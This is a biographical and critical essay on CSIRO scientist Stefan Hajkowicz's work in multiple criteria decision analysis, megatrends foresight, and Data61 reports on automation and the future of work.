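# Stefan Hajkowicz: from decision analysis to foresight and AI strategy at CSIRO

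## Training and research on environmental decisions, 1996 to 2009

Stefan Hajkowicz is an Australian geographer and decision analyst who has worked since 1999 for the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), Australia's national science agency. Hajkowicz spent the first ten years there mostly on multiple criteria analysis (MCA), a family of methods for ranking options against several objectives measured in different units. In 2009 Hajkowicz moved into strategic foresight, the structured study of plausible futures to improve present decisions. Work on artificial intelligence came later, but a 2025 guide to choosing AI projects deals with much the same problem as the early papers, namely which of many worthy proposals an organisation should fund.

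Hajkowicz received a first-class honours degree in cartography and geographic information systems from the University of Queensland in 1996, a doctorate from the same university in 2000, and later a postgraduate diploma in economics from the University of New England. CSIRO's staff profile, *Dr Stefan Hajkowicz*, gives the doctorate's field as geography and the diploma's year as 2003, while the author page at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, gives natural resource management and 2002. It is unclear which year is correct, but the two fields are probably different labels for the same work, since Hajkowicz wrote the thesis, *An evaluation of multiple objective decision support for natural resource management*, in a department of geographical sciences and planning.

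Hajkowicz continued to work on the subject of his thesis at CSIRO Land and Water in Adelaide. In *Supporting Decisions*, Hajkowicz, Young and Hatton MacDonald (2000) reviewed the methods available to land and water managers and advised them on which to use. One aim was to discuss how the choice of method might influence the decision, and Hajkowicz worked on that question for most of the decade.

### How multiple criteria analysis works

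A water agency choosing between a dam, a recycling plant and a campaign to repair leaking pipes has to compare cost in dollars, yield in volumes of water, and harm to habitat, perhaps measured only by an expert's score out of ten. Hajkowicz and Higgins (2008), in *A comparison of multiple criteria analysis techniques for water resource management*, describe the usual procedure in eight steps. The analyst chooses the options, chooses the criteria, and scores each option on each criterion in a table (the "evaluation matrix"). The scores are then converted to a common scale, the criteria are weighted, and the options are ranked. The last two steps are to vary the inputs to see how far the ranking depends on them, and to make a decision.

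The common scale places each raw score x between the worst and best scores for that criterion. Where more is better, the formula is v = (x − min)/(max − min), where min and max are the lowest and highest scores any option gets on the criterion. Where less is better, as with cost, it is v = (max − x)/(max − min). Either way, the best option on a criterion gets 1 and the worst gets 0. In weighted summation, the simplest method, each criterion has a weight w, the weights add up to 1, and an option's total is u = Σ w·v.

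Here is an invented example, with made-up units.

| Option | Cost | Yield | Habitat | Rescaled cost, yield, habitat | Total with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 100 | 50 | 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Recycling plant | 80 | 30 | 6 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Leak repair | 20 | 10 | 10 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The recycling plant's cost score is (100 − 80)/(100 − 20) = 0.25, and its total under the first set of weights is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.45. From the same measurements, an agency that cares mainly about yield builds the dam, while one that weights the criteria more evenly repairs the leaks and ranks the dam last, which completely reverses the order.

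Before any of this, the analyst checks whether any option is "dominated", meaning that another option does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. A dominated option cannot be the right choice. The analyst should also drop any criterion on which all options score the same, because it doesn't help to choose between them.

Weighted summation also assumes that a strong score on one criterion makes up for a weak score on another, so a dam that ruins a wetland can still rank first because of its yield. Hajkowicz and Higgins acknowledge this and add that the straight-line conversion may also be wrong, because the first hectare of habitat saved may matter far more than the thousandth. They write that analysts can correct for both problems but often overlook them.

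### Getting weights out of people

Because weights can reverse a ranking, it matters how the analyst obtains them. In *An Evaluation of Multiple Objective Decision Support Weighting Techniques*, Hajkowicz, McDonald and Smith (2000) tested five techniques with 55 community decision makers in five regions of Queensland. The participants used MCA to assess environmental projects proposed for funding from the Natural Heritage Trust, an Australian government fund. They weighted the criteria in five ways: distributing a fixed number of points among them, rating each one, ranking them, using a graphical method, and comparing them in pairs. They then judged each technique on how easy it was to use and how much it helped clarify the problem.

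They felt uncomfortable allocating points and generally preferred to rank the criteria. Their reactions don't show whether ranking captures a person's preferences better than points do.

This preference creates a problem, because an order shows which criterion matters most but not by how much, and a weighted sum needs numerical weights. One solution is the range of value method, which considers every set of weights that fits the stated order, finds each option's best and worst possible total, and ranks the options by the midpoint. In the invented example, suppose the agency will say only that yield matters at least as much as cost, and cost at least as much as habitat. The dam's total can then lie anywhere from 0.33 to 1.00, the recycling plant's from 0.38 to 0.50, and leak repair's from 0 to 0.67. The ranges overlap, so the stated order alone does not determine which option is best. The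 midpoints (0.67, 0.44 and 0.33) put the dam first, but ranking by midpoint is a choice the agency did not make.

Hajkowicz soon tried both kinds of weighting on a real problem. Along the lower Murray River in South Australia, dairy farmers flooded their paddocks with river water and pumped the excess back, along with bacteria and salt. In *An Evaluation of Options for Managing the Lower Murray Reclaimed Irrigation Areas*, Hajkowicz, Wheeler and Young (2002) compared eleven ways of managing the area, with a panel of ten people from state agencies and community groups. The panel named 33 possible criteria and cut them to 18 by voting, and the consultants reduced those to six. The six criteria, with their average weights, were health risk (26%), economic efficiency (24%), salt loads (18%), employment (16%), wetland habitat (9%) and tourism (7%).

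Business as usual ranked last for every member of the panel, but the top-ranked option depended on what the analysts averaged, even with the same panel, data and weighted-sum method. When they averaged the members' weights and ranked the options once, sprinklers with evaporation basins came first. When they ranked the options separately for each member and averaged the ranks, a plan to restore the most viable areas and turn the rest over to other agriculture came first, and the sprinkler plan fell to third. The order also differed from that of a benefit-cost analysis of the same options, which Hajkowicz and colleagues attributed to the criteria that had no dollar value.

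They wrote that the "real value of MCA" lies in learning about a complex problem, and that decision makers who reject a model's ranking have not failed. The Murray results support this modest claim better than they would support a claim to have found the best option.

### Does the choice of method matter?

By the middle of the decade, Hajkowicz had moved to CSIRO Sustainable Ecosystems in Brisbane. The number of MCA methods had by then become a problem. *A Review of Multiple Criteria Analysis for Water Resource Planning and Management* (Hajkowicz and Collins, 2007) covered 113 published water studies from 34 countries. Water managers used MCA heavily to evaluate policies, plan strategy and select infrastructure. The most common techniques were fuzzy set analysis, which lets a score belong partly to more than one category; paired comparison; and outranking, in which the analyst compares each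 option with every other and adds up its wins and losses.

If those techniques ranked the same options differently, a manager could pick whichever one gave the ranking they wanted. To test whether the rankings differed, Hajkowicz and Higgins applied five methods to six water problems from the published literature, keeping each problem's scores and weights unchanged. The methods were weighted summation; the range of value method; PROMETHEE II, an outranking method; compromise programming, which scores each option by its distance from an imaginary option that is best on every criterion; and Evamix, which handles measured quantities and orderings separately. They measured overall agreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which is 1 when all the methods produce the same order and 0 when there is no agreement.

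| Problem | Options | Criteria | Data | Kendall's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City water projects, Zahidan, Iran | 8 | 9 | Mixed | 0.81 |
| Danube projects, Austria | 12 | 32 | Mixed | 0.91 |
| National water plan, Lebanon | 5 | 11 | Mixed | 1.00 |
| Irrigation policy, Andhra Pradesh, India | 6 | 3 | Cardinal | 1.00 |
| Reservoir upgrades, Paraguaçu basin, Brazil | 12 | 6 | Cardinal | 0.98 |
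| Irrigated farming, northern plains, Thailand | 10 | 7 | Cardinal | 1.00 |

In each of the six problems, every method ranked the same option first. The lowest correlation between any two rankings was 0.29, where 1 means identical order, between Evamix and the range of value method in the Iranian problem.

Hajkowicz and Higgins trace the disagreement to the mixture of data. Cardinal data are measured amounts, such as dollars or megalitres, so the size of the gap between two values is meaningful. Ordinal data give only an order, such as good, fair and poor. If these ratings are coded as 3, 2 and 1, a weighted sum treats the step from poor to fair as equal to the step from fair to good, even though no one has judged them equal. Evamix counts only which of two options is ahead on an ordinal criterion, but counts the size of the difference on a cardinal one. If two options scored 9 and 10 on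 an ordinal habitat criterion and a third scored 2, weighted summation would treat the top two as nearly equal, while Evamix would count the 10 as fully ahead of the 9. In the Iranian study, the analysts had measured only two of the nine criteria and judged the rest, so the two methods could treat most of the criteria differently.

The explanation fits Iran well but the other two mixed problems less well. In Lebanon, all five methods agreed perfectly. In Austria, Evamix correlated at 0.97 with weighted summation, while the range of value method correlated at about 0.75 with every other method. The range of value method ignores the size of the weights, which is enough to explain why it differs, whatever the data. It was also the only method that differed from the others in Brazil, where all the data were cardinal.

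Some of the agreement is guaranteed by the algebra. In the form of PROMETHEE II that Hajkowicz and Higgins chose, an option's final score is a constant times the difference between its weighted sum and the average weighted sum, so the ranking is always the same as in weighted summation. Compromise programming has an exponent that sets how heavily it penalizes large shortfalls. When the exponent is 1, an option's distance from the ideal is 1 minus its weighted sum, which again gives the same ranking. The published correlations among these three methods are all 1.00, as expected, so the test compared something closer to three methods than five. If the three equivalent methods are counted as one, the published correlations for the Iranian problem imply a Kendall's coefficient of about 0.71 instead of 0.81.

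The choice of problems may also have increased the agreement between methods. Two of the problems had only five or six options, which left little room for the rankings to differ. Hajkowicz and Higgins also kept dominated options in the tables, including four of the ten in the Thai case, and any sensible method will rank a dominated option below the one that beats it. Fuzzy set analysis, one of the most common techniques in the 2007 review, was not tested.

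They advised spending less effort on choosing an algorithm and more on choosing the options, criteria and weights, and that advice still holds. If anything, the algebra strengthens it, since some of the elaborate methods are mathematically equivalent to a weighted sum, which a manager can run in a spreadsheet and check step by step. But the test held the weights fixed, so it doesn't show whether rankings would survive a change in the weights, which reversed the order in the invented example.

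### Spending under a budget

Environmental agencies usually have to choose the best set of projects they can fund from many applications within a fixed budget. *Development of a Natural Resource Management Investment Decision Support System* (Marinoni, Higgins and Hajkowicz, 2007) describes software for this, the Multi-Criteria Analysis Tool (MCAT). MCAT uses compromise programming to give each project a benefit score, then treats the choice as a "knapsack problem", maximising Σ f·x while keeping Σ a·x ≤ b. Here f is a project's benefit, a is its cost, b is the budget, and x is 1 for a funded project and 0 for a rejected one.

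This can change the answer. With a budget of 100 in the invented example, the agency could afford either the dam alone or both the recycling plant and leak repair, so the dam has to be better than those two combined, not just better than each one separately.

Checking every combination becomes impractical as the list of projects grows, so MCAT uses two shortcuts. Local search ranks projects by benefit per dollar, funds them from the top until the money runs out, and then swaps funded projects for unfunded ones as long as a swap improves the result. Tabu search also accepts swaps that make the result worse, so that it can move past a selection that no single swap would improve. It keeps a list of recent moves to avoid cycling through the same selections.

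Marinoni and colleagues tested both methods on 95 bids to NatureAssist, a Queensland scheme that pays landholders to protect natural assets on their property. The bids totalled about A$3 million, and the test assumed a budget of A$2 million. Experts from the state's environmental agency had weighted 25 criteria, and the analysts multiplied each bid's score by the area of the property. Local search selected 71 bids with a total benefit of 71,132.3, and tabu search selected 69 with a total of 71,134.5, about 0.003% higher. The two selections matched for 94% of the bids. As in the comparison of ranking methods, the more refined mathematics made almost no difference to the result, which depended almost entirely on the scores.

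In *Are you spending the money wisely?*, an address to a modelling congress in Cairns, Hajkowicz (2009) put Australian governments' commitments to several large environmental programs since 1990 at A$6.51 billion. He remarked that auditors and Treasury had often struggled to understand how the funds were targeted and what they returned. CSIRO had applied its models, or was applying them, to NatureAssist, the Great Barrier Reef rescue package, the Natural Heritage Trust and a program to cut nutrients in drains that feed the Swan River in Western Australia. The A$6.51 billion is the total committed to the large programs, not the amount allocated using these models. Agencies did use the tools, but Hajkowicz did not report in the address whether the reef or the rivers improved as a result.

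### The economists' objection

Many economists thought multi-criteria analysis (MCA) was a mistake. The established way to judge public spending is benefit-cost analysis, which puts a dollar value on every effect of a project and compares the gains with the costs. Gillespie (2001), in *Multi-Criteria Analysis*, told Australia's agricultural economists that MCA's "subjective and arbitrary procedures" only obscured the trade-offs between objectives. Dobes and Bennett (2009), in *Multi-Criteria Analysis*, called the method "fundamentally flawed in principle" and open to abuse by special-interest groups.

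Dobes and Bennett, both at the Australian National University, followed this with a short policy brief, *Multicriteria Analysis and the Emperor's new clothes*, which named CSIRO's Sustainable Ecosystems division, where Hajkowicz worked, as a major proponent of the method. They argue that there is no theoretical basis for choosing the criteria, the scoring scale or the weights, so these depend on who takes part. They describe a focus group that met in Canberra in November 2009 to set weights for the environmental effects of building materials. It emerged afterwards that none of the participants had understood categories such as "terrestrial eco-toxicity", and the list of criteria did not include cost.

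They also argue that MCA does put prices on nature, but implicitly. In their made-up example, equal weights for vegetation and cost imply that 1,500 hectares of bushland are worth $14,000. This is correct, and it applies to the dam too, where an agency that chose the weights by feel would have set a price for water without noticing. One unit of yield is worth six units of cost under the first set of weights and one and a half under the second.

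Hajkowicz responded by widening the toolkit while keeping benefit-cost analysis in it. *Taking a closer look at multiple criteria analysis and economic evaluation* (Hajkowicz 2006) places MCA beside three economic tools: benefit-cost analysis, cost effectiveness analysis (the cost of each unit of a single outcome) and cost utility analysis (the cost of each unit of a combined benefit score). The choice among them should depend partly on how far the environmental goods in question can be valued in money. Hajkowicz returned to the theme in a 2008 journal article, which Exaly's *Stefan Hajkowicz publications by year* lists as "Rethinking the economist's evaluation toolkit in light of sustainability policy". A year earlier, Marinoni and colleagues had left benefit-cost analysis out of MCAT for a practical reason, because it needs a monetary value for every issue and social, ecological or historical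 issues are difficult to value that way.

The economists have the stronger argument about weights. The 2008 comparison does not address their objection because it never varied the weights, and in the Murray study even the method of averaging ten people's views changed which option ranked first. But their claim that MCA has no theory behind it is too strong. *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, by Keeney and Raiffa, had set out in 1976 the conditions under which adding up weighted values makes sense, and the Canberra focus group is evidence of a badly run exercise more than of an unsound method. Benefit-cost analysis also requires judgement when nobody buys or sells the thing being valued. The Murray study took a reasonable middle course by making the benefit-cost ratio one of its six criteria and restricting it to effects that analysts could readily measure in dollars.

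A remaining objection to MCA is that its scores have no units, so they can be used to rank the bids to a fund but not to show that any bid is worth the money. If all 95 bids were bad, the best of them would still come first. Value for money was the more important question for the Treasury officials Hajkowicz described in Cairns, who were trying to work out what the country had got for its A$6.51 billion.

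## Megatrends and the founding of CSIRO Futures, 2009 to 2022

Hajkowicz came to foresight through the environmental models. In an interview for Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenario Planning* (2020), Hajkowicz recalled that putting different numbers into a water decision did not change the result, whereas changing the criteria did, and that how the options were defined was crucial. This is slightly oversimplified, given how much the averaging of weights mattered in the Murray study, but it helps explain the move. The models could only rank the options they were given, and people choose those options according to what they expect to happen.

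In 2009 a senior colleague sat Hajkowicz down in a Canberra restaurant and they started a project on global megatrends, according to The Weekend Edition's interview *Stefan Hajkowicz, principal scientist in strategic foresight, CSIRO*. Hajkowicz, Cook and Littleboy (2012) write in *Our Future World* that CSIRO wanted to use the project internally to guide its long-range investment. The work became public by accident in early 2010, when an overseas consulting firm's video link failed at a large conference in Melbourne and the CSIRO team presented its own megatrends instead. Naughtin, Hajkowicz and colleagues (2022) add in a later revision of *Our Future World* that the facilitator, the journalist Kerry O'Brien, had asked whether there was a Plan B. Outside organisations began asking for similar studies, and CSIRO set up CSIRO Futures to do them. By 2012 the team's clients included the property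 group GPT and the Australian Sports Commission.

The dates of Hajkowicz's leadership are less clear. The Weekend Edition interview, from when the book *Global Megatrends* (2015) was new, calls Hajkowicz "Leader of CSIRO Futures". The 2012 report lists Hajkowicz as first author but names no leader. The publisher's page for the book credits Hajkowicz's work with the creation of the unit but gives no dates. By February 2020 Hajkowicz was leading a foresight team at Data61, CSIRO's data research arm. Hajkowicz may well have led CSIRO Futures from the start, but these sources confirm the role only in about 2015.

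### From a hundred trends to a handful

The 2012 definitions describe a trend as an important pattern of social, environmental or economic activity that will play out in the future, and a megatrend as a major shift where many trends intersect that will substantially change how people live. For the first version, Hajkowicz and a CSIRO colleague, James Moody, gathered about 100 trends from 40 colleagues. They cut these to 19, then merged them into five megatrends, as the news item *CSIRO Goes in for Prognostication* (2010) recounts.

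They also named eight "megashocks", sudden events whose timing and size are very hard to predict. According to CSIRO's press release, *Megatrends and megashocks* (2010), they chose the eight that mattered most to Australian science and technology from 36 global risks the World Economic Forum had identified in 2009. A summary by TABLE (2010) lists them as asset price collapse, a slowing Chinese economy, oil and gas price spikes, extreme weather related to climate change, pandemic, biodiversity loss, terrorism and nanotechnology risks.

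The 2012 revision followed a longer procedure. From 2009, CSIRO staff could add trends to a shared tool on the internal network and edit one another's entries. This grew into a database that also drew on statistics offices, the World Bank, the United Nations and academic journals. The team interviewed scientists and the directors of CSIRO's flagship research programs. Participants at a two-day workshop in Brisbane then grouped the trends, and the team used the groups to identify megatrends. The authors wrote the report after arguing by email for several weeks over titles and concepts.

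The megatrend "Virtually here", for example, groups trends related to life moving online, including online shopping (then about 6% of Australian retail sales), teleworking, freelancing websites and cybercrime. It also includes a Sydney bank that gave up fixed desks and reportedly needed 20% less floor space. Most of the trends come with a figure and a reference, but the megatrend as a whole has no measure or probability.

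Hajkowicz and colleagues explain their aim with the futures cone, a diagram that widens further into the future as certainty falls. The narrowest part holds "probable" futures, which analysts can forecast from past data. The widest part holds all "possible" futures, which they thought were too speculative for decision makers to trust. CSIRO aimed for the "plausible" futures in between. Evidence of each megatrend already existed, and the team expected it to develop further over the next twenty years.

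The last step was to draw the megatrends as overlapping circles. The authors call the overlap "the tube", after the hollow of a breaking wave, and say an organisation is surfing the tube if its business would work in all possible futures. But the circles represent changes happening at the same time, not alternative futures. The overlap between ageing and life online, for example, contains things that both changes affect, such as older people's use of online services. To find a plan that works in all possible futures, an organisation needs to test it in several different ones, perhaps one where China's economy keeps growing fast and one where it stalls. The authors define such scenarios in their methods chapter but do not build any.

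### Where judgement comes in

People decide which trends to enter, which belong together, and what to call the result. The 2022 revision has a tidier procedure, in which the team sets the scope, scans for trends, screens and ranks them for relevance and evidence, clusters those with common causes or effects, and writes the narrative. Naughtin and colleagues call the approach "data-driven", but they give no rule for how much two trends must share to belong in one cluster, so a different team could produce a different list from the same database.

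Hajkowicz's own lists also varied. The book, published in May 2015, lists seven megatrends. *Riding the waves of innovation and globalisation for the next 20 years* (Hajkowicz, 2015), a set of slides from the same month, has at least eight headings, including "Planetary Pushback" and "Porous Boundaries". The variation is not a serious fault, since geographers also disagree about where regions begin and end, but it does mean that the number of megatrends is not a finding.

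A megatrend would be wrong if the trends inside it stopped or reversed, for example if online shopping lost its share of retail sales or if economic activity moved back from Asia toward the Atlantic. The authors set no such test, and some of their megatrends could fit almost any outcome. "Going, going ... gone?" covers both the loss of species and the human effort to save them, and the authors added the question mark deliberately. "Forever young" includes both rising obesity and a fitness boom. In practice, only the narrower statements inside each megatrend can be checked.

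### Four lists in twelve years

Naughtin and colleagues match their 2022 headings to the older ones. The 2010 headings in the table are matched by subject.

| 2010 | 2012 | 2015 book | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More from less | More from less | More from less | Leaner, cleaner and greener |
| None | Going, going ... gone? | Going, going ... gone? | Adapting to a changing climate |
| None | The silk highway | The silk highway | Geopolitical shifts |
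| Divergent demographics | Forever young | Forever young | The escalating health imperative |
| i World | Virtually here | Virtually here | Diving into digital |
| A personal touch | Great expectations | Great expectations | Unlocking the human dimension |
| On the move | None | None | None |
| None | None | The innovation imperative | Increasingly autonomous |

In 2012 the authors expected the content and definitions to stabilise in later revisions, but the book added a megatrend in 2015, and by 2022 CSIRO had renamed all the megatrends.

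Some of the new names reflect changes in CSIRO's thinking. "On the move" included the idea that people would commute further to work, but two years later CSIRO wrote that technology would free many workers from going to a fixed workplace. "The silk highway" was about Asian growth bringing Australia new markets, tourists and cultural ties. Its successor, "Geopolitical shifts", is about the war in Ukraine, disrupted trade and record defence spending. The matching table in the 2022 report makes the darker outlook explicit, contrasting a period of rapid Asian growth with an uncertain future.

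The same table mistakenly lists "The innovation imperative" among the 2012 megatrends. The 2012 report has only six megatrends, and this is not one of them.

The 2012 report also dropped the megashocks, defining the term but listing none. In 2022, Australian Geographic's *These megatrends will shape Australia's future* put the COVID-19 pandemic among the things that people could barely have guessed at in 2012. But CSIRO had named pandemic influenza as a megashock in 2010. CSIRO deserves only modest credit, because the item came from the World Economic Forum's list and the world had just been through the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

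The largest omission from the 2012 report was artificial intelligence, which it never mentions. The closest it comes is a remark about software that recommends songs based on a person's music library. CSIRO acknowledged the gap in an article for the Australian Institute of Company Directors after the 2022 revision came out. AI could have gone under either of two categories in the 2012 toolkit, "disruptive technologies" or "weak signals" (scraps of little-known information that might point to major change).

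By 2022, one of the megatrends was mostly about AI. Naughtin and colleagues report that AI's share of peer-reviewed publications rose from 0.8% in 2000 to 3.8% in 2019. They also describe three scenarios from other researchers, in which AI's growth continues, levels off, or gives way to another "winter" of low investment in the early 2020s. Growth continued after the report came out in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

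### Checking the dated statements

The 2012 report contains dozens of figures about future years, most of them from other organisations. Enough time has passed to check these five.

| Statement in the 2012 report | Whose it was | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Eight billion people by 2025 | United Nations | The UN dated the eight billionth person to November 2022 |
| A market-set Australian carbon price by 2015 | Australian government policy | Parliament abolished the carbon price in July 2014 |
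| At least 12% of Australian employees teleworking by 2020 | Australian government target | About 25% worked from home at least weekly before the pandemic |
| Chinese residents the most common visitors to Australia by 2016 | Apparently CSIRO, extending official arrivals data | China took first place in 2017–18, and New Zealand regained it after the pandemic |
| Diabetes the leading cause of disease burden by 2023 | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Coronary heart disease ranked first in 2023 |

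The population statement was right, though the milestone came about three years earlier than the UN expected. The telework target looks easily met, but having a "teleworking arrangement" is not quite the same as working from home once a week. The statement about Chinese visitors was a straight extrapolation of a recent trend. It was nearly right about the date but wrong about how long the lead would last.

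The most instructive error concerned the carbon price. The authors wrote that the price would become flexible by 2015 because that was government policy. The opposition had already promised to repeal the carbon price, so its abolition was plausible in the futures cone's sense, but the authors did not mention the possibility. They were more careful about other countries, writing that Brazil, Russia, India and China might introduce some form of carbon pricing in the coming decades. China opened a national carbon market in 2021.

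The broad directions have proved more accurate than the dates. Online shopping rose from about 6% of Australian retail sales to 16.3% in 2020–21, partly because of the pandemic. Other bodies supplied most of the numbers, so their accuracy or inaccuracy is not strong evidence about CSIRO's foresight. CSIRO itself chose and grouped the trends, and the omission of AI is a serious flaw in its 2012 list.

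### The critics and CSIRO's reply

Some early readers were unimpressed. *Present Megatrends* (2010), a blog post by a visitor at CSIRO's ICT Centre in Canberra, described the first version as a readable popular-science summary, useful but with nothing new and no unifying theme. An environmental lawyer who heard Hajkowicz speak in Brisbane that July objected in Climate Shifts' *Our Future World* that the report treated climate change as only a minor part of one megatrend and left out ocean acidification. The lawyer also quoted Hajkowicz as saying "we must fix poverty before we fix climate change", and thought the analysis put too much faith in markets and technology.

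The complaint about climate was sound, and CSIRO's later lists partly addressed it. In 2012, climate change shared a heading with biodiversity, and ocean acidification was still missing. Climate change got its own heading in 2022.

The American writer John Naisbitt popularised the word "megatrends" in his 1982 bestseller *Megatrends*, which Naughtin and colleagues acknowledge as a significant influence. Richard Slaughter, a futures scholar and fierce critic of popular futurism, reviewed work on megatrends in a 1993 paper, "Looking for the real 'megatrends'". His general complaint is that such work lacks rigour and does not examine the assumptions beneath social trends. Futures Garden, a website about ideas of the future, suggests that megatrends such as globalisation and digitalisation can be seen as expressions of "Future Imaginaries", roughly the pictures of the future that a society shares.

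The charge of unexamined assumptions applies only partly to CSIRO. The 2012 report treats Asian growth largely as a source of customers for Australia, but it also discusses hunger and slums, and cites experiments in which richer people were more likely to lie and cheat. The demand for rigour is harder for CSIRO to meet, because it has no stated rule for deciding which megatrends belong on its list.

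Hajkowicz said in the 2020 interview that another weakness is a bias against publishing futures that seem negative, and that some scenario work has to happen behind the scenes because the results are too troubling for public debate. If so, published foresight is probably rosier than what its writers privately consider plausible. The 2012 report does lean that way. Its chapter on ageing opens by calling older people an asset, and it suggests that "a window of opportunity" would have been an equally good name for the megatrend on species loss.

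CSIRO usually replies to criticism by saying that foresight prepares people for decisions and does not predict. The AICD article says there is "no crystal ball" and recommends megatrends as a structure for conversations among staff, customers and investors. In *Global Megatrends*, a set of slides with the same title as the book, Hajkowicz (2016) argued against relying on forecasts by plotting the US Department of Energy's oil price forecasts against the actual price. The Canberra Times called him a "respected CSIRO futurist" in *Just because the world is changing it isn't necessarily ending*. He described himself more plainly in the 2020 interview, as a geographer by background, and Hajkowicz and Naughtin (2022) say in *Report identifies seven 'global megatrends' shaping the 21st century* that they work in "strategic foresight".

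The reply works well for scenarios, which describe several futures without choosing among them, but less well for megatrends. Each list describes one direction of change, and the 2012 report repeatedly states that things "will" happen. In 2012 CSIRO deliberately aimed for the plausible rather than the probable, but by 2022 it was using megatrends to understand "probable changes". Its 2022 press release, *Seven megatrends that will shape the next 20 years*, likened megatrends to a wind tunnel for testing strategies. But engineers learn from a wind tunnel by varying the wind, whereas a single list of megatrends provides only one set of conditions for testing a strategy.

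When CSIRO launched the 2012 revision, its chief executive, Clark (2012), wrote that the 2009 work "has proven valid". Only three years had passed, and CSIRO was replacing four of the five original headings.

If the purpose is better decisions, the megatrends should be judged by the decisions they informed. Naughtin and colleagues give the example of GPT, which used the megatrends to inform A$1.2 billion of investment in warehouses and logistics between 2012 and 2015. They write that this led to a 12.7% increase in net operating income. The investment fits "Virtually here", which had noted that every online purchase sets off a chain of deliveries. But anyone in commercial property could see online shopping growing, and without a comparison with GPT's competitors it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the megatrends.

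## Data61, the AI Ethics Framework and the AI Roadmap, 2015 to 2022

In August 2015 two federal ministers announced that CSIRO would merge its digital researchers with National ICT Australia (NICTA), an information technology research centre. The new unit would be called Data61 and led by the technology entrepreneur Adrian Turner (CSIRO, 2015). An Australian government web page, *Data61*, dates its formation to 2016. Both dates are defensible, because NICTA was to remain a separate legal entity until at least July 2016 for funding purposes, according to iTnews' *NICTA no more as CSIRO takes over*.

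Hajkowicz took the foresight work to Data61 and led its Insight Team. A speaker biography, Integrity 20's *Stefan Hajkowicz*, describes the team as researchers and consultants who examined trends, risks and opportunities in the digital economy. The programme of Creative Innovation 2019, a Melbourne conference, adds that they helped organisations "navigate digital disruption". That phrase is vague, and the team's reports give a better idea of what clients received.

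### An early view of AI risk

Hajkowicz was talking publicly about AI by the time Data61 began. The undated Weekend Edition interview is almost certainly from mid-2015, since it describes *Global Megatrends*, published that May, as a new book and mentions an upcoming conference on 18 September.

The interviewer asked whether Hajkowicz shared the fears of Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking about AI. Hajkowicz replied that AI was positive and that he could see no "feasible pathway" to robots overtaking humans. He worried instead about the change in how people live and work, which he expected to be rapid and uneven. He thought governments and industry did not understand this change well. He said some people would lose their jobs and not find new ones.

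He gave no argument for the first view, and his failure to see a path is weak evidence that there isn't one, especially since his 2012 list of megatrends had left out AI. The worry about work was better grounded, because his team had already been studying the subject for several months when he gave the interview.

### The 2016 workforce report

*Tomorrow's Digitally Enabled Workforce* (Hajkowicz, Reeson and colleagues, 2016) described plausible futures for Australian jobs up to 2035. The Department of Employment, the Australian Computer Society and ANZ Bank paid for the work, and Boston Consulting Group contributed staff and expertise. The project ran for a year from March 2015, according to *Future of work in 2035* (School of International Futures, 2024), a case study for Britain's Government Office for Science. The team reviewed the literature, interviewed experts, rated how vulnerable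 Australian jobs were to digital technology, and tested draft scenarios on about 70 people at a workshop.

The 2012 megatrends report had defined scenarios but had not built any. This report built four by combining two uncertainties: how many tasks machines take over and how far firms change the way they employ people.

| Scenario | Automation of tasks | Change in employment models | Question for Australia |
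|---|---|---|---|
| Lakes | Limited | Limited | What happens to local jobs if the rest of the world goes digital? |
| Harbours | Significant | Limited | What happens to displaced workers? |
| Rivers | Limited | Significant | How does the country compete in a global freelance market? |
| Oceans | Significant | Significant | Does everyone make the transition? |

The four scenarios improve on a single list of megatrends because a training college or a bank can check its plans against each one. Hajkowicz and colleagues gave the scenarios no probabilities, but they expected more automation than in 2016 in all four.

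They also expected change to speed up after 2020, and illustrated this with the story of the inventor of chess, whose reward starts at one grain of rice and doubles with every square of the board. The debt is manageable for the first half of the board and ruinous after that. One of their examples was a forecast by the chipmaker Intel that the number of connected devices would rise from 15 billion in 2015 to 200 billion in 2020. They combined this with Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's usefulness grows with the square of the number of devices on it. Since (200/15)² is about 178, the "internet of things" would be about 178 times as useful within five years. They called this a crude approximation. The research firm IoT Analytics counted about 22 billion connected devices in 2020, which by the same formula would make the network only about twice as useful as in 2015.

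#### Where the 44% came from

The report's best-known figure is that 44% of Australian jobs were potentially at high risk of automation. It derives from a 2013 study of the United States by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at the University of Oxford, and was not CSIRO's own estimate. They and a group of machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on nine features of those occupations, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. They classed occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high risk, and these employed 47% of American workers.

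In 2015 the consulting firm PwC and, separately, Edmonds and Bradley at the Department of Industry and Science applied the method to Australia. Hajkowicz and colleagues took the 44% figure from these two studies and credited both in the body of their report. But in the executive summary, which is the part most people read, they credited Frey and Osborne, who had not studied Australia.

The method treats each occupation as a whole, so it can't distinguish a bookkeeper who mostly enters invoices from one who mostly advises clients. It also gives no timeframe. The 2019 ethics discussion paper, which Hajkowicz co-wrote, was more careful, citing the 44% alongside a 2018 OECD study that found 14% of jobs at high risk and another 32% likely to change substantially.

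The one analysis Hajkowicz and colleagues did themselves deserved more attention than the 44% figure. They matched about 350 Australian occupations to an American database that scores the importance of 41 work activities, grouped the activities into four clusters, and examined which clusters were associated with job growth since 1991. Occupations that relied on people skills such as negotiating and coaching added up to 43% more jobs than average, while those that relied on machines and physical work fell up to 55% below average. Knowledge work in general grew no faster than average, although the most skilled knowledge jobs did. This evidence is about the past, but it comes from Australian employment rather than a judgement about what machines might someday do.

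Their judgements about what machines could not do have proved less accurate. They listed medical diagnosis and legal writing among the tasks unlikely to be automated for decades, and language models were drafting legal documents within seven years. But they also warned readers, in the same paragraph, to expect surprises. An influential economics paper had used driving as its example of a task that computers could not do, a few years before Google demonstrated a driverless car.

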